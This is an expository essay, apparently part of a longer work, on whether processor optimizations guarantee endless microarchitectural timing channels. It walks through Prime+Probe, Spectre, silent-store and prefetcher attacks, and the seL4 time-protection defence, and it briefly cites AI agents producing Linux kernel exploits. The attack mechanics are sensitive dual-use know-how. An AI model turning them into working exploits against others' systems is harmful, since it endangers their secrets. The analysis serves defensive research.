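# Whether processor optimizations guarantee an endless supply of leakage channels

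## How hidden processor state reveals secrets, and what an endless supply would mean

A microarchitectural timing channel leaks information from a program through the time that operations take, even though the processor computes every result correctly. These channels arise from the features that make processors fast. A chip keeps copies of recently used data in fast memory, predicts which way a program will branch, and skips work when the values involved make it unnecessary. The time saved depends on what a program did or on the data it handled, so anyone who can measure the saving learns a little about that program or its data.

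Researchers have reported such channels on commercial chips for about two decades. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an attack called Branch Target Reuse on processors from all three companies. Some computer architects expect new channels to keep appearing indefinitely because, in their view, every optimization leaks and designers keep adding more. But some operating-system researchers think the channels can be closed permanently, because two programs share only a finite amount of hardware and a system can control all of it by dividing it, erasing its state or scheduling its use.

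### What the instruction set leaves out

The instruction set architecture, or ISA, is the documented behaviour of a processor that software may rely on. It specifies, for example, that a certain instruction adds two registers and puts the sum in a third, but not how long the addition takes. Hill (2019), in *Micro-architectural & Architectural Implications of Meltdown & Spectre*, defined architecture in this sense as "the timing-independent functional behavior of a computer". The microarchitecture is the hidden machinery a particular chip uses to carry out the instructions, including its caches, predictors and buffers.

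Instruction set architectures (ISAs) have deliberately left out timing since at least IBM's System/360 of 1964. This lets cheap and expensive machines run the same programs, and it lets designers make new chips faster without breaking existing software. If an ISA fixed how long every memory read takes, for example, designers could not add a cache.

A program cannot read the processor's hidden state directly, but it can infer some of it by timing its own work. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) explains that the ISA abstracts away the resources holding this state because they are irrelevant to functional correctness, but they still affect execution speed. A chip can therefore pass every test of its documented behaviour and still reveal secrets. *Position paper* (Lowe-Power, Akella and colleagues) notes that neither Meltdown nor Spectre, the two attacks that brought the subject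 to public notice in January 2018, exploits an incorrect implementation of the ISA. A finding on one chip does not necessarily apply to another, because processors with the same ISA may differ in how they predict branches and handle hidden state. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these differences change both the conditions for an attack and the effect of a defence.

### A cache with 64 sets

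A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in fixed-size blocks called lines. The address of a line determines which group of slots, or set, it may occupy. Take a cache with 64 sets, each with room for eight lines of 64 bytes, which makes 32 kilobytes in all. The lowest six bits of an address pick out a byte within a line, and the next six bits pick out the set. Suppose that a read from this cache takes 4 clock cycles, and that a read of a line no longer there takes 14 because the processor must fetch it from a slower cache. (The numbers are illustrative.)

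A spy program first fills the cache by reading 512 lines of its own data, eight for each of the cache's 64 sets. The victim has a table of 64 entries, each one line long, laid out so that entry 0 falls in set 0, entry 1 in set 1 and so on. When the victim runs, it reads the entry whose number is its secret, 37. The processor puts that entry in set 37 and evicts one of the spy's lines to make room. The spy then reads its lines again and times each set. The eight reads take 32 cycles in total for every set except set 37, where the evicted line makes one read slow and raises the total to 42.

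The spy now knows six bits of the address the victim read, and because of how the victim laid out its table, those six bits are the secret. The spy has not seen the entry's contents or any other part of the victim's memory. With entries of 4 bytes instead of 64, sixteen neighbouring entries would share each line, the whole table would take up four sets, and the same measurement would reveal only two of the six bits. The leak is thus a definite function of the victim's data. This technique is called Prime+Probe, and *Opening Pandora's Box* (Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues, 2021) stresses that it exposes only the address bits that select the set, and only if the attacker filled that set beforehand. A real victim also reads other data, which disturbs other sets, so an attacker usually repeats the measurement many times.

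### Side channels, covert channels and Spectre

The spy and the victim in this example belong to different security domains. A security domain is a program or group of programs that must not learn another domain's secrets. Common examples are two customers' virtual machines on one cloud server and two web pages in one browser. The victim gave its secret away unintentionally, which makes the path a side channel. The same cache can also serve as a covert channel, in which two programs that are forbidden to communicate do so on purpose. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The spy, now the receiver, fills the cache sets, and for each set the sender either replaces a line to signal a 1 or leaves the lines alone to signal a 0. With 64 sets, the sender can transmit 64 bits a round, compared with the six bits that the spy learned from the unwitting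 victim.

Defenders have reason to study covert channels even when they fear only side channels. A side channel can't leak information faster than a covert channel through the same mechanism could, so closing the covert channel also closes the side channel. Even a slow leak can expose a secret that is short and long-lived, such as a web server's encryption key.

Spectre made the two kinds of channel harder to tell apart. It relies on transient execution, in which a processor runs instructions on a wrong prediction and then discards their results. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that needs only two lines of code. The victim checks that a number supplied from outside is smaller than the length of an array. If it is, the victim reads the byte at that position, multiplies it by 256, and uses the product as a position in a second array. The attacker first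 supplies several valid numbers, which trains the branch predictor to predict that the check will succeed. Then the attacker supplies a number far too large while the array's length is not in the cache. Fetching the length may take several hundred cycles. Meanwhile the processor acts on the prediction, reads a secret byte from beyond the end of the array, and reads the second array at a position that depends on that byte. When the length arrives, the processor discards both results, but the line it fetched from the second array stays in the cache. The attacker identifies that line by timing, and so learns the byte.

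The last step uses a cache channel that researchers had known about for years. Spectre added a way to make the program send data through that channel that it would never send when executed correctly. Ge and colleagues describe the attack as a covert channel whose sender the attacker assembles from pieces of the victim's own code. Some of the many variants published since 2018 leak new data through an old channel, so a count of attacks overstates the number of places where processors leak.

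### Three sources of leakage

In the cache example, the victim has finished by the time the spy measures, so the leak depends on information left in the cache. Branch predictors also hold such state, as do prefetchers (which fetch data before a program asks for it) and the buffers that store recent address translations. A system can in principle clear this state by resetting it before another security domain runs, or keep each domain's state separate by giving each its own share of the hardware. Both methods belong to what Ge et al. call time protection, the operating-system mechanisms that stop one domain from affecting the speed of another.

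Other channels exist only while two programs compete for the same resource. The wires that connect a chip's cores to each other and to memory can carry only a limited amount of traffic, so when one program sends a lot, another program's requests are delayed. The pattern of delays reflects the first program's activity. Erasing state does not help because nothing remains afterwards, but the channel disappears if the two programs take turns using the whole machine. The large cache that several cores share allows both kinds of channel, since it stores data and several programs use it simultaneously.

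Leakage can also come from a single instruction whose duration depends on its operands. A multiplier may return early when one of the numbers is 0 or 1, because the answer is obvious. Suppose an ordinary multiplication takes three cycles and an early return takes one. A program that multiplies a thousand large numbers by a secret then finishes about 2,000 cycles sooner if the secret is 0 or 1 than if it is larger. The observer needs only a clock to detect this, not a cache or wire shared with the victim. It can even run on a different machine, since attackers can exploit secret-dependent timing remotely, as Ge and colleagues noted in 2016. Neither dividing the hardware between domains nor erasing every buffer when domains switch affects this kind of leak.

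Programmers guard against such leaks with constant-time code, in which no secret affects a branch, a memory address or the inputs of an instruction known to vary in duration. The code can still leak if an instruction varies in duration without programmers knowing it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues listed integer division and floating-point arithmetic as instructions that already reveal something about their operands on a typical server processor, but they took integer multiplication to be safe there. It would not be safe on a chip with the early-return multiplier. Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, went further and wrote that modern processors violate the usual constant-time assumption that only branches and memory accesses leak. They propose using measurements to work out a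 leakage contract for each chip, a precise statement of what it may reveal through timing, because vendors do not supply one.

### Four things that "endless supply" can mean

People who say the supply of channels is endless may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

One claim is that every optimization leaks something. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assert that every microarchitectural optimization makes the use of some resource depend on a program's data, and so may reveal information about that data to anyone who can monitor the resource. They also introduce leakage descriptors, functions that map an optimization's inputs to the outcomes an observer can distinguish. The claim is about each optimization individually, so it would hold even for a processor with three optimizations that never changed. The leak may also be as small as the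 fact that a public loop counter has reached zero.

Another claim, which is a forecast about engineers and markets, is that new optimizations will keep arriving. *Opening Pandora's Box* argues that chips no longer gain much speed from smaller transistors, so designers turn to more exotic techniques, many of them already in the research literature. As a recent example, ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* reported that the AI accelerator in a recent Intel server chip saves energy by powering down parts of itself, and that a program without special permissions can observe the fluctuations and tell whether an AI model was trained on a given piece of data. If optimizations never stop arriving and each one leaks, the list of leaks will grow without limit. A fixed set of remedies could still be enough if each new leak depends on state that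 the system already erases or divides.

Some of the new leaks may not cross a boundary that matters. A leak harms no one if the data is public or if the only possible observer was entitled to it. Leaks range from harmless to disastrous, and experts disagree about where a given flaw falls. TONTOU, an attack from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exploits the brief interval between when a processor cleans its branch predictor and when it next uses it. According to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*, the researchers read protected memory on an AMD system at about five bytes per second and obtained the file that holds password hashes in five of ten runs. AMD issued a patch. Intel planned no further mitigation, saying that real exploitation depends on too many factors.

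The remaining claim is that at any moment a deployed machine has leaks that nobody has found. This could be true even of a chip whose design never changes again, so it does not depend on future optimizations. It can be demonstrated only in retrospect. *Intel's Memory Leak Nightmare* (Meierhans, 2025) reported one such case, a flaw in the timing of Intel's branch predictors that affected every Intel processor since 2018, the oldest of which had been in use for about seven years. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues inferred from the rush of discoveries after 2018 that processors had grown complex faster than attackers could search them for flaws. On that reading, the number of published attacks reflects how many hours a small research community has worked and is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

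A superhuman attacker would make the most difference in finding leaks that already exist. An attacker's skill does not affect which optimizations chip designers build or whether those optimizations leak. But a leak does no harm until someone finds it, and much of the practical safety of today's machines may depend on how few people can. A far better searcher could make many undiscovered leaks usable at once, with no change in the hardware. How much it gained would depend on how many leaks there are to find.

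Such a conversion has already happened in software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) described a run in which AI agents searched the core of the Linux operating system, listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and ended with working exploits for 948 distinct flaws at an average cost of $1,279. All of those flaws existed before the run. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the comparison with hardware is loose, because anyone can read the Linux source code while the design of a commercial processor is usually secret. Agents have begun to work around that secrecy. Lyu and colleagues' system designs experiments on a closed chip, writes the test programs and interprets the timings. On one commercial processor, it answered correctly in 81.3% of attempts at 16 questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The questions were of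 familiar kinds, such as how many return addresses a predictor can hold, so the result is evidence that agents can reduce the work of mapping a chip, but not yet that they can find new channels. Hardware also takes longer to repair. Linux developers had patched 61 of the flaws by the time OpenAI's ten-day scan and review ended, whereas the researchers who found the leak in Intel's AI accelerator warned that a redesign could take years to reach users.

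## The case that every optimization leaks

How much a better searcher could find depends partly on whether fast hardware can exist without leaks. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make the most systematic argument that it cannot. They reviewed decades of research on faster processors and worked out what each design would reveal if built. They reasoned that chip designers in need of ideas would turn to published designs. They identified seven classes of optimization that would put new data at risk. When they wrote, in 2021, researchers had found only limited forms of a few of these in commercial chips.

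### The argument, premise by premise

An optimization makes some cases use fewer resources than others, as the cache and the early-return multiplier do. Which case arises depends on the program's data, so its use of hardware (cycles, cache slots, places in a queue) also depends on that data. Anyone who can observe that use can rule out some possible values of the data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues state the conclusion cautiously, writing that every optimization "potentially reveals" information to such an observer.

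For many optimizations, simple arithmetic shows that saving time makes timing depend on data. Suppose an operation takes 10 cycles in its slowest case and 6 on average. Some inputs must then take fewer than 10 cycles, and an observer with a precise enough clock can tell them from the slowest ones. The same holds for any operation whose average time is below its worst case.

This makes the leak hard to remove without losing the benefit. A system can hide the difference by padding, or waiting until a fixed time has passed, but padding every operation to the worst case probably cancels what the optimization gained. Accepting a small leak is also risky. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that leaking even one bit per run makes many critical applications impossible to protect, because an attacker who can repeat the run with different inputs can slowly extract the whole secret.

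The last premise is that designers will turn to more exotic techniques as Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, slows. Smaller transistors speed up an operation regardless of its data. Without that gain, designers have more reason to look for unnecessary work, such as repeated calculations or writes that change nothing, and finding it requires examining the data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues noted that Intel had patented one of the designs they studied, and that the organizers of a design competition had linked renewed interest in another to the fading of Moore's law. Flanders, Sharma and colleagues likewise wrote in *Avoiding Instruction-Centric Microarchitectural Timing Channels Via Binary-Code Transformations* that companies and researchers are patenting, researching and implementing new optimizations at an increasing rate.

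This premise gives a reason to expect more such designs, but it is weaker than the others because it depends on what manufacturers choose to do. They can also use transistors for more cores or wider arithmetic units, which need not treat any value specially. And they can withdraw an optimization after selling processors that include it. *Zero-Store Elimination and its Implications on the SIKE Cryptosystem* (2025) examines one that Intel withdrew in this way.

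### Leakage descriptors

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use leakage descriptors to specify what an optimization reveals. A descriptor's inputs can include instructions currently in the processor, hidden state such as the contents of a cache, and documented state such as registers and memory. The descriptor returns a whole number for each combination of inputs, and combinations that an observer cannot tell apart get the same number. If the descriptor can return *n* different numbers, a single observation reveals at most log₂ *n* bits.

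An adder that finishes every addition in one cycle has a descriptor that returns 0 for all operands. Because there is only one possible outcome, the observer learns log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

A multiplier that skips the multiplication when either operand is 0 has two outcomes, so each multiplication reveals at most one bit. It usually reveals much less. A random 32-bit secret is 0 about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the observer nearly always sees the slow case and learns only that the secret is not 0. If the other operand is public and equal to 0, the multiplier skips the work whatever the secret is, and the observer learns nothing about the secret. An attacker who can choose the other operand will therefore make it nonzero.

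For the cache with 64 sets from the earlier example, the descriptor returns 0 if the line is already in the cache. Otherwise it returns the number of the set that the line goes into, plus one so that set 0 does not look like a hit. That gives 65 outcomes, so each observation reveals at most log₂ 65 bits, or about 6.02. The calculation assumes that the attacker and the victim share no memory and that the cache picks the line to evict at random. Under other replacement rules, the choice of line can also reveal information, so the descriptor needs more outcomes.

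The last example is the silent store. A store is an instruction that writes a value to memory, and it is silent if the same value is already there. A processor with this optimization compares the two values and skips the write if they match. The descriptor has two outcomes, equal and unequal, as the multiplier's does. The multiplier always compares the secret with 0, but here the attacker may be able to choose the value it is compared with.

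Suppose a victim repeatedly writes a 32-bit secret to a memory location whose previous contents the attacker controls. The attacker puts a guess there, lets the victim run, and observes whether the store was silent. Testing the whole word takes up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) guesses, or up to 50 days at a thousand guesses a second. If the attacker can make the comparison cover one byte at a time, each byte takes up to 2⁸ = 256 guesses, so all four take at most 1,024, or about one second at the same rate. In both cases, the optimization reveals at most one bit per observation.

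The attack also works in reverse, with the secret already in memory and the attacker supplying the value to write. A wrong guess then overwrites the secret, so the attacker has to wait for the victim to restore it before trying again.

### Seven classes of optimization

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues started from a typical server processor, which already exposes memory addresses, branches and the operands of division and floating-point instructions. They then added one class of optimization at a time and recorded what else became unsafe.

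| Class | How it saves work | What it newly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Computation simplification | Shortens or skips an operation when an operand makes the answer easy | Operands of integer addition, logic and multiplication; further facts about operands of division and floating-point arithmetic |
| Pipeline compression | Handles only the low-order part of a number when the rest is zeros | Operands of integer addition, logic and multiplication; further facts about operands of division; register contents |
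| Silent stores | Skips a write that would not change memory | Values being written; values already in memory |
| Computation reuse | Looks up the result of an earlier identical calculation | Operands of integer addition, logic and multiplication; further facts about operands of division and floating-point arithmetic |
| Value prediction | Guesses a result before it is ready and redoes later work if the guess was wrong | Results of arithmetic; values read from memory |
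| Register-file compression | Lets registers with equal or similar values share storage | Results of arithmetic; register contents |
| Data memory-dependent prefetching | Reads values in memory to work out which data to fetch next | Values in memory |

Computation simplification and pipeline compression act only on the instructions currently in the processor. In one form of pipeline compression, an arithmetic unit performs two operations at once if all four of their operands fit in 16 bits. An attacker running on the same core can submit operations with small operands. The unit then combines the attacker's operation with the victim's exactly when the victim's operands are also small.

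Silent stores, computation reuse and value prediction all reveal whether one value equals another, so the guessing attack applies to each. With computation reuse, for example, an attacker who can get a calculation into the table of past results can find out whether the victim later repeats it. Value prediction can also leak in a second way. *Analysis of Root Causes and Defense Strategies for Attacks on Microarchitectural Optimizations* (2022) notes that if a program's use of the predictor depends on a secret, an attacker could infer the secret by watching the predictor's tables.

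Register-file compression and data memory-dependent prefetching respond to stored values, so a program can expose a secret without computing on it in any particular way. Careful programming therefore helps less. One version of register-file compression looks for registers that contain 0 or 1. Its descriptor returns a separate yes or no for each register, so a file of 16 registers would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible outcomes and reveal up to 16 bits at once.

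Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that the seven classes of optimization together leave no operand, result or stored value safe. This follows from their table, but only for a chip with all of these optimizations. A chip that added only silent stores would still protect the operands of an integer addition. "Unsafe" also covers anything from revealing whether a number is 0 to revealing the number itself, so the conclusion doesn't mean that an attacker learns every value in full.

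### The prefetcher that reads memory contents

An ordinary prefetcher uses the addresses a program has already read to predict which it will read next. If a program reads every tenth line, the prefetcher fetches the next few lines in that series. This method fails when a program finds each address by reading another value, as programs that process graphs often do. Such a program may go through an array Z, use each value as a position in an array Y, and use the value found there as a position in an array X.

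A data memory-dependent prefetcher follows the same chain of lookups ahead of the program. In the three-level design that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analysed, the prefetcher reads Z[i+4], four steps ahead, and uses the value as an index into Y. It then uses the value it finds there as an index into X and fetches the corresponding cache line, without any information about where the arrays end.

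Suppose an attacker runs a program in a sandbox, an environment that checks every memory access so that the program can't read anyone else's data. Y begins at address 10,000 and has one-byte entries. The attacker stores the number 50,000 just past the end of Z, in memory it is allowed to write. As the loop nears the end of Z, the prefetcher reads this number and then reads the byte at address 60,000, which lies outside the sandbox. If the byte is 83, the prefetcher fetches X[83]. The attacker uses timing to find out which line entered the cache and so learns the byte, or at least the bits that select the cache set. By storing 50,001 instead, it can read the next byte.

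The two-level design stops one step earlier. It reads 50,000 from Z and fetches the line that contains Y[50,000]. The secret byte enters the cache, but the prefetcher does nothing that depends on its value. The fetched line reveals only the number 50,000, which the attacker wrote into Z. At most, the two-level design can expose the few values just past the end of Z, if they belong to somebody else.

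The three-level design lets the attacker choose an address and learn what it contains. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this a universal read gadget. They knew of no earlier optimization outside transient execution that allowed this under realistic assumptions about software. The gadget can read from the start of Y to the top of memory, which in the worst case includes all the victim's data. Defences that restrict transient instructions would not stop it, because no instruction in the program attempts the forbidden read. *SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) reports that several Apple, Intel and Arm processors are now known to contain prefetchers that read memory contents, although their designs differ from this one.

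### Evidence from simulation and analysis

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had no processor with the three-level prefetcher, so they argued from its published design. They wrote a loop over three arrays that should trigger the prefetcher, and submitted it to eBPF, a part of Linux that checks users' small programs and then runs them inside the operating system. eBPF accepted the program once it contained a check after each array lookup. The resulting machine code read the arrays in the pattern that triggers the prefetcher, with no other memory reads between those of arrays Z and Y. Since the prefetcher has no record of where arrays end, they concluded that the attack would work. This is good evidence about the design, but an actual chip could have restrictions that the published version lacks.

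One test of silent stores used Gem5, a program that simulates a processor in detail, and targeted a constant-time implementation of the AES cipher. In the test, a server encrypts the victim's data and then the attacker's. Each encryption leaves eight 16-bit intermediate values in memory, and the next encryption overwrites them. A store is silent if the attacker's value matches the one the victim left in the same place. The attacker knows its own key and chooses its own text, so it can try all 65,536 possibilities for each of the eight values, which takes at most 524,288 attempts. With all eight values, it can calculate the victim's key.

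One skipped store normally has no visible effect because the processor does other work in the meantime. The researchers therefore added instructions that removed the relevant line from the cache after the processor had compared the values but before it wrote. A store that was not silent then had to wait for the line to return, and it blocked the stores behind it until their queue filled and the processor stalled, whereas a silent store left the queue immediately. When they applied this to one of the eight stores, the encryption took more than 14,000 cycles in total, and its running time differed by over 100 cycles between a right and a wrong guess.

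The experiment shows that a single silent store can change the running time enough for an attacker to measure. However, the researchers inserted the extra instructions into the victim's program by hand. A real attacker would have to find a suitable sequence already in the program or use another thread to remove the cache line. The simulated queue also held only five stores, which made it easy to fill.

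Barthe, Chuengsatiansup and colleagues (2024) examined all seven classes in *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures*. They considered the 2021 descriptors informal and often incomplete. For example, the descriptor for computation reuse does not specify how the table of past results changes as a program runs, although an attacker needs to know what is in the table. They wrote 18 executable models covering the seven classes, ordinary caches, simpler prefetchers and cache compression. They ran 25 implementations of cryptographic algorithms from five software libraries on up to 100 pairs of inputs that differed only in their secrets, and counted a leak when a model produced different observations for the two inputs. Every implementation, including those proved to be constant-time, leaked under some of the models.

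In one case, the leak came from a standard precaution. X25519, a method for agreeing on an encryption key, has to swap two numbers if a secret bit is 1 and leave them alone if it is 0. A branch would reveal the bit, so the program performs the same steps either way. It computes a value that marks where the two numbers differ, sets that value to 0 if the secret bit is 0, applies it to both numbers, and writes both back to memory. When the bit is 0, both writes store what was already there, and a processor with the silent-store optimization skips them. The program does one such swap for each bit of the key, so an observer who sees the skipped writes can recover the whole key. *Zebrafix* (2025) explains that software can avoid this leak by first writing a different value to the same location.

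Barthe and colleagues caution that their models simplify real hardware and that two designs of the same optimization may leak different things. They also assume that an attacker sees every observation immediately and without noise. Their results support the claim that these optimizations would endanger existing software, but don't show how hard it would be to attack a particular chip.

### Uniform and case-dependent speed-ups

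A faster adder is a counterexample to the claim that every optimization leaks. If an old chip took two cycles for every addition and a new one takes one, the time an addition takes still reveals nothing about the numbers being added. This speed-up is uniform, meaning it is the same for all inputs. The argument applies only to case-dependent speed-ups, which favour some inputs over others.

One could reply that the faster adder is just a better circuit, and that "optimization" means something that exploits special cases. The universal claim would then be true by definition, but it would no longer rule out making processors faster without leaks. Uniform instructions are also common. Downs (2020) wrote in *Hardware Store Elimination* that the timing of most instructions on mainstream processors does not depend on their data. Dinesh, Garrett-Grossman and Fletcher similarly define safe instructions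 as those whose use of hardware does not depend on their operands.

The adder is safe only against an observer who measures time at a constant clock frequency. An addition that takes one cycle for all operands may still use more power for some of them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues excluded power measurements and changes in clock frequency from their study. Barthe and colleagues note that attackers have exploited power use both directly and through its effects on a processor's heat and frequency. To leak nothing at all, an optimization would also have to keep power use, heat and clock frequency the same for all operands.

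Even a case-dependent speed-up may depend only on information that is not secret. One form of computation reuse looks up past results by the values of the operands, so it reveals something about those values. Another form looks them up by the names of the registers that held the operands. Those names are part of the program's text, so this form reveals only which instructions ran, which is already public in constant-time code. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report that the value-based form is fastest but that the register-based form still gives a substantial speed-up. They see such changes as a promising research direction, so they are less pessimistic than their sentence about every optimization suggests.

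Sprengers and colleagues go further by redesigning the prefetcher that reads memory. Software marks the secrets in memory, and the prefetcher neither fetches anything nor changes its own state based on marked data. It still saves time by following pointers through public data. They proved that, in their formal model, adding this prefetcher exposes no additional secrets. They also built the design into a research processor, where it increased the chip's area by 0.5% and slowed benchmark programs by 0.36% on average and 3.3% at most. This weakens the argument that hiding a leak must cancel the benefit, because the design gives up the savings only on secrets, whereas padding gives them up on all data. However, the design depends on software marking every secret correctly, and the proof covers only this type of prefetcher.

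### From "potentially reveals" to "guarantees"

The word "potentially" allows for all these exceptions. If an optimization treats two inputs differently, someone can write a program in which a secret determines which input is used. So every case-dependent optimization with measurable effects can leak a secret in some possible program, but not necessarily in any particular one. For example, an ordinary cache is case-dependent, but Barthe and colleagues found that the X25519 swap leaks nothing under the standard cache model, because the addresses the swap uses do not depend on the key.

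The seven classes also can't establish that every optimization leaks, because Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues selected them for exposing data that earlier attacks could not reach. They also looked at optimizations that rewrite parts of a program while it runs, and found that many of these reveal only which branches the program took, which attackers could already learn. A new optimization may therefore expose no new kind of information.

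A guarantee of endless new channels also requires that the forecast about manufacturers hold and that some of the new optimizations get past existing protections. The work on silent stores and prefetchers shows how serious the resulting leaks could be. But the argument also assumes that an attacker can monitor the hardware in question. Whether a program in another security domain can do so depends on how the system shares that hardware.

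## The case that the channels are finite and can be closed

A program can observe another domain's use of the hardware only if that use changes how fast the program runs. Gernot Heiser, Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and colleagues, who research operating systems and security, have built a defence on this condition. In *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*, Heiser, Murray and Klein trace microarchitectural timing channels to competition for shared hardware of limited capacity. They conclude that a system can close the channels by dividing that hardware between domains, without anyone having to work out what each optimization reveals.

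### The argument from shared hardware

Suppose two programs run on the same chip and are not allowed to communicate. One can affect the other's speed only through a resource they share.

A chip contains a fixed amount of circuitry, so two programs can share only a finite number of resources. Heiser and colleagues leave this step implicit, but their central requirement, that software be able to divide all shared hardware, depends on it. The system can either partition a resource between domains or flush it between their turns, but it must partition any hardware that two domains use at the same time.

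Once the system has dealt with everything on the list, no channel between the domains remains, whatever an optimization does with its hidden state. For example, researchers must know how computation reuse's table of past results changes as a program runs to predict what it reveals, but emptying the table before another domain runs prevents the leak without that knowledge.

A new optimization therefore adds at most a few more things to divide or reset. Even if Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues are right that every optimization may leak, and manufacturers keep adding optimizations forever, the number of channels between domains could stay at zero. The argument doesn't cover a program that reveals its own secret through the time it takes to answer a request.

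The argument also depends on knowing every item on the list, which a finite list does not guarantee, and on the hardware giving the system a way to divide or reset each one.

### Lampson's problem and Kemmerer's matrix

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to confine a program so that it could work on someone's data without passing the data to anyone else. He pointed out that the program might leak the data through what he called covert channels, such as its effect on how busy the machine is.

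In 1983, Richard Kemmerer proposed the shared resource matrix, a systematic way to look for leakage channels. The rows list the attributes of all shared resources, such as whether a file is locked or how full a disk is, and the columns list the operations that programs can perform. Each cell records whether the operation can read the attribute, modify it, or both. An attribute that one program can modify and another can read is a possible channel. For a timing channel, the receiver must also have a clock, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver's operations take.

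The matrix can reveal a channel only if the analyst listed the attribute it uses. Heiser's group adds hidden hardware state to the list and, instead of searching for individual channels, applies a rule to everything on the list.

For a long time, covert channels mainly concerned the designers of military systems. Ge and colleagues argued in 2019 that cloud servers, phone apps and scripts in web pages had made these channels a general problem, because people now routinely run strangers' code next to their own. They wanted operating systems to protect timing as they already protect memory, by enforcing the protection on every program, whether or not it cooperates.

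### Dividing the caches and the kernel

Ge and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4, a microkernel, or very small kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control over the machine.

They divided the larger caches by page colouring. An operating system hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB, and chooses which physical page each program gets. In a large cache, some of the address bits that select the set belong to the page number, so the choice of page also determines which sets the page's data can occupy. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same colour. A cache of size *S* with *w* lines per set and pages of size *P* has *S*/(*wP*) colours.

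The Intel machine's second-level cache held 256 KiB in sets of eight lines. With 4 KiB pages, that gives 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. The lines were 64 bytes long, so the cache had 512 sets, and each colour covered 64 of them. If the victim gets only pages of the first four colours and the spy only pages of the other four, the victim's data cannot evict the spy's, so the spy learns nothing from using Prime+Probe on this cache.

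The first-level cache from the earlier example holds 32 KiB in 64 sets of eight lines, so the formula gives 32/(8 × 4) = 1 colour. Every page spreads over all 64 sets, so the system cannot partition this cache by colour and must flush it instead.

Colouring increases memory use because two domains can no longer share a physical page. Without it, cloud providers could store identical pages from different customers only once. But sharing even read-only code creates channels, and Ge and colleagues knew of no public cloud provider that shared pages between customers.

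Even when programs' own memory is coloured, they can still leak information through the kernel, which they all use. Ge and colleagues showed this with two programs whose memory was fully coloured. In each round, the sender made one of three system calls (requests to the kernel) or none, and the receiver timed its accesses to the part of the cache that the kernel uses to serve those calls. The receiver learned 0.79 bits per 2-millisecond round, or 395 bits per second.

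To fix this, they gave each domain its own copy of the kernel. At startup, the first program sorts all free memory by colour into one pool per domain. It then copies the kernel's code, stack and nearly all its data into each pool and starts each domain on its own copy. seL4 suits this approach because its kernel never allocates memory for itself after startup. Programs supply the memory for the kernel's records about them, so those records automatically have the domain's colour. With separate kernels, the estimated leak fell to 0.6 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per round, too small for the measuring tool to resolve.

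On the Intel machine, all the kernels share about 9.5 KiB of data per core, mostly scheduling queues and tables for handling interrupts and devices. They need this data to hand the processor to one another. If one domain left only part of it in a cache, the next domain might detect the difference. The kernel therefore reads every cache line of this data before each domain starts, so that all of it is in the fastest cache whatever ran before.

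Interrupts, the signals that make the processor pause its current work to respond to a device, need similar treatment. In one test, each program ran for 10 milliseconds at a time. The sender set a timer to go off 13 to 17 milliseconds later and then slept. The timer interrupted the receiver 3 to 7 milliseconds into the receiver's turn, and the timing of the interrupt carried 0.9 bits of information. Time protection assigns each source of interrupts to one domain and blocks it while other domains run. With this protection, the estimated leakage was 0.5 millibits, no more than noise would produce.

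### What happens at a switch

When a domain's turn ends, a timer interrupts it and the kernel carries out these steps:

1. Block all interrupts.
2. Switch to the next domain's kernel and program.
3. Allow the interrupts that belong to the next domain.
4. Flush the first-level caches, the stored address translations and the branch predictors.
5. Read all the data that the kernels share.
6. Wait until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
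7. Set the timer for the next turn and start the program.

Reading the shared data has to come before the wait, because the read takes longer if some of the data has dropped out of the larger caches, and the wait hides that difference. The wait must also be long enough to cover a system call still running when the turn ends. Otherwise, a program could delay the switch by making a slow call at the last moment.

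The flush needs padding because it takes longer after a program that has modified more cache lines. Memory may not yet have the modified data, so the processor must write those lines back before it can erase them.

Suppose, for illustration, that flushing a 512-line first-level cache takes 1,000 cycles plus 10 for each modified line, and ignore the other work at the switch. The flush takes 1,000 cycles if the sender modifies no lines and 6,120 if it modifies all of them. The receiver runs next and reads the clock to find out how long it was away, so the flush's duration passes on information from the sender even though the flush erases that information from the cache. There are 513 possible numbers of modified lines, so a single switch could reveal up to log₂ 513 bits, or about 9.

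If the kernel waits until 7,000 cycles after the timer interrupt, it waits 6,000 cycles in the first case and 880 in the second, and the receiver starts at the same time in both. If the designer had chosen 5,000 cycles instead, every flush of more than 400 modified lines would overrun, and the sender could still signal by varying the number of modified lines between 401 and 512. The padding must therefore cover the worst case, and Heiser and colleagues want manufacturers to guarantee a maximum time for it.

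Time protection pads once per turn rather than after every operation, so the padding takes little time. Ge and colleagues padded each switch to about 59 microseconds on their Intel machine, which is 0.6% of a 10-millisecond turn.

The duration of the flush leaked 1.4 bits per switch on an Arm processor and about 8 millibits on an Intel processor. Padding reduced the Intel figure to about half a millibit. On the Arm processor, the estimates after padding were 16 millibits when the receiver timed its own turn and 210 millibits when it timed the gap between turns. Both were within the range that noise alone would produce in that test. The second result is weak evidence that padding closed the channel, because a real leak of a fifth of a bit could go undetected in noise of that size.

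### Measured channels, before and after

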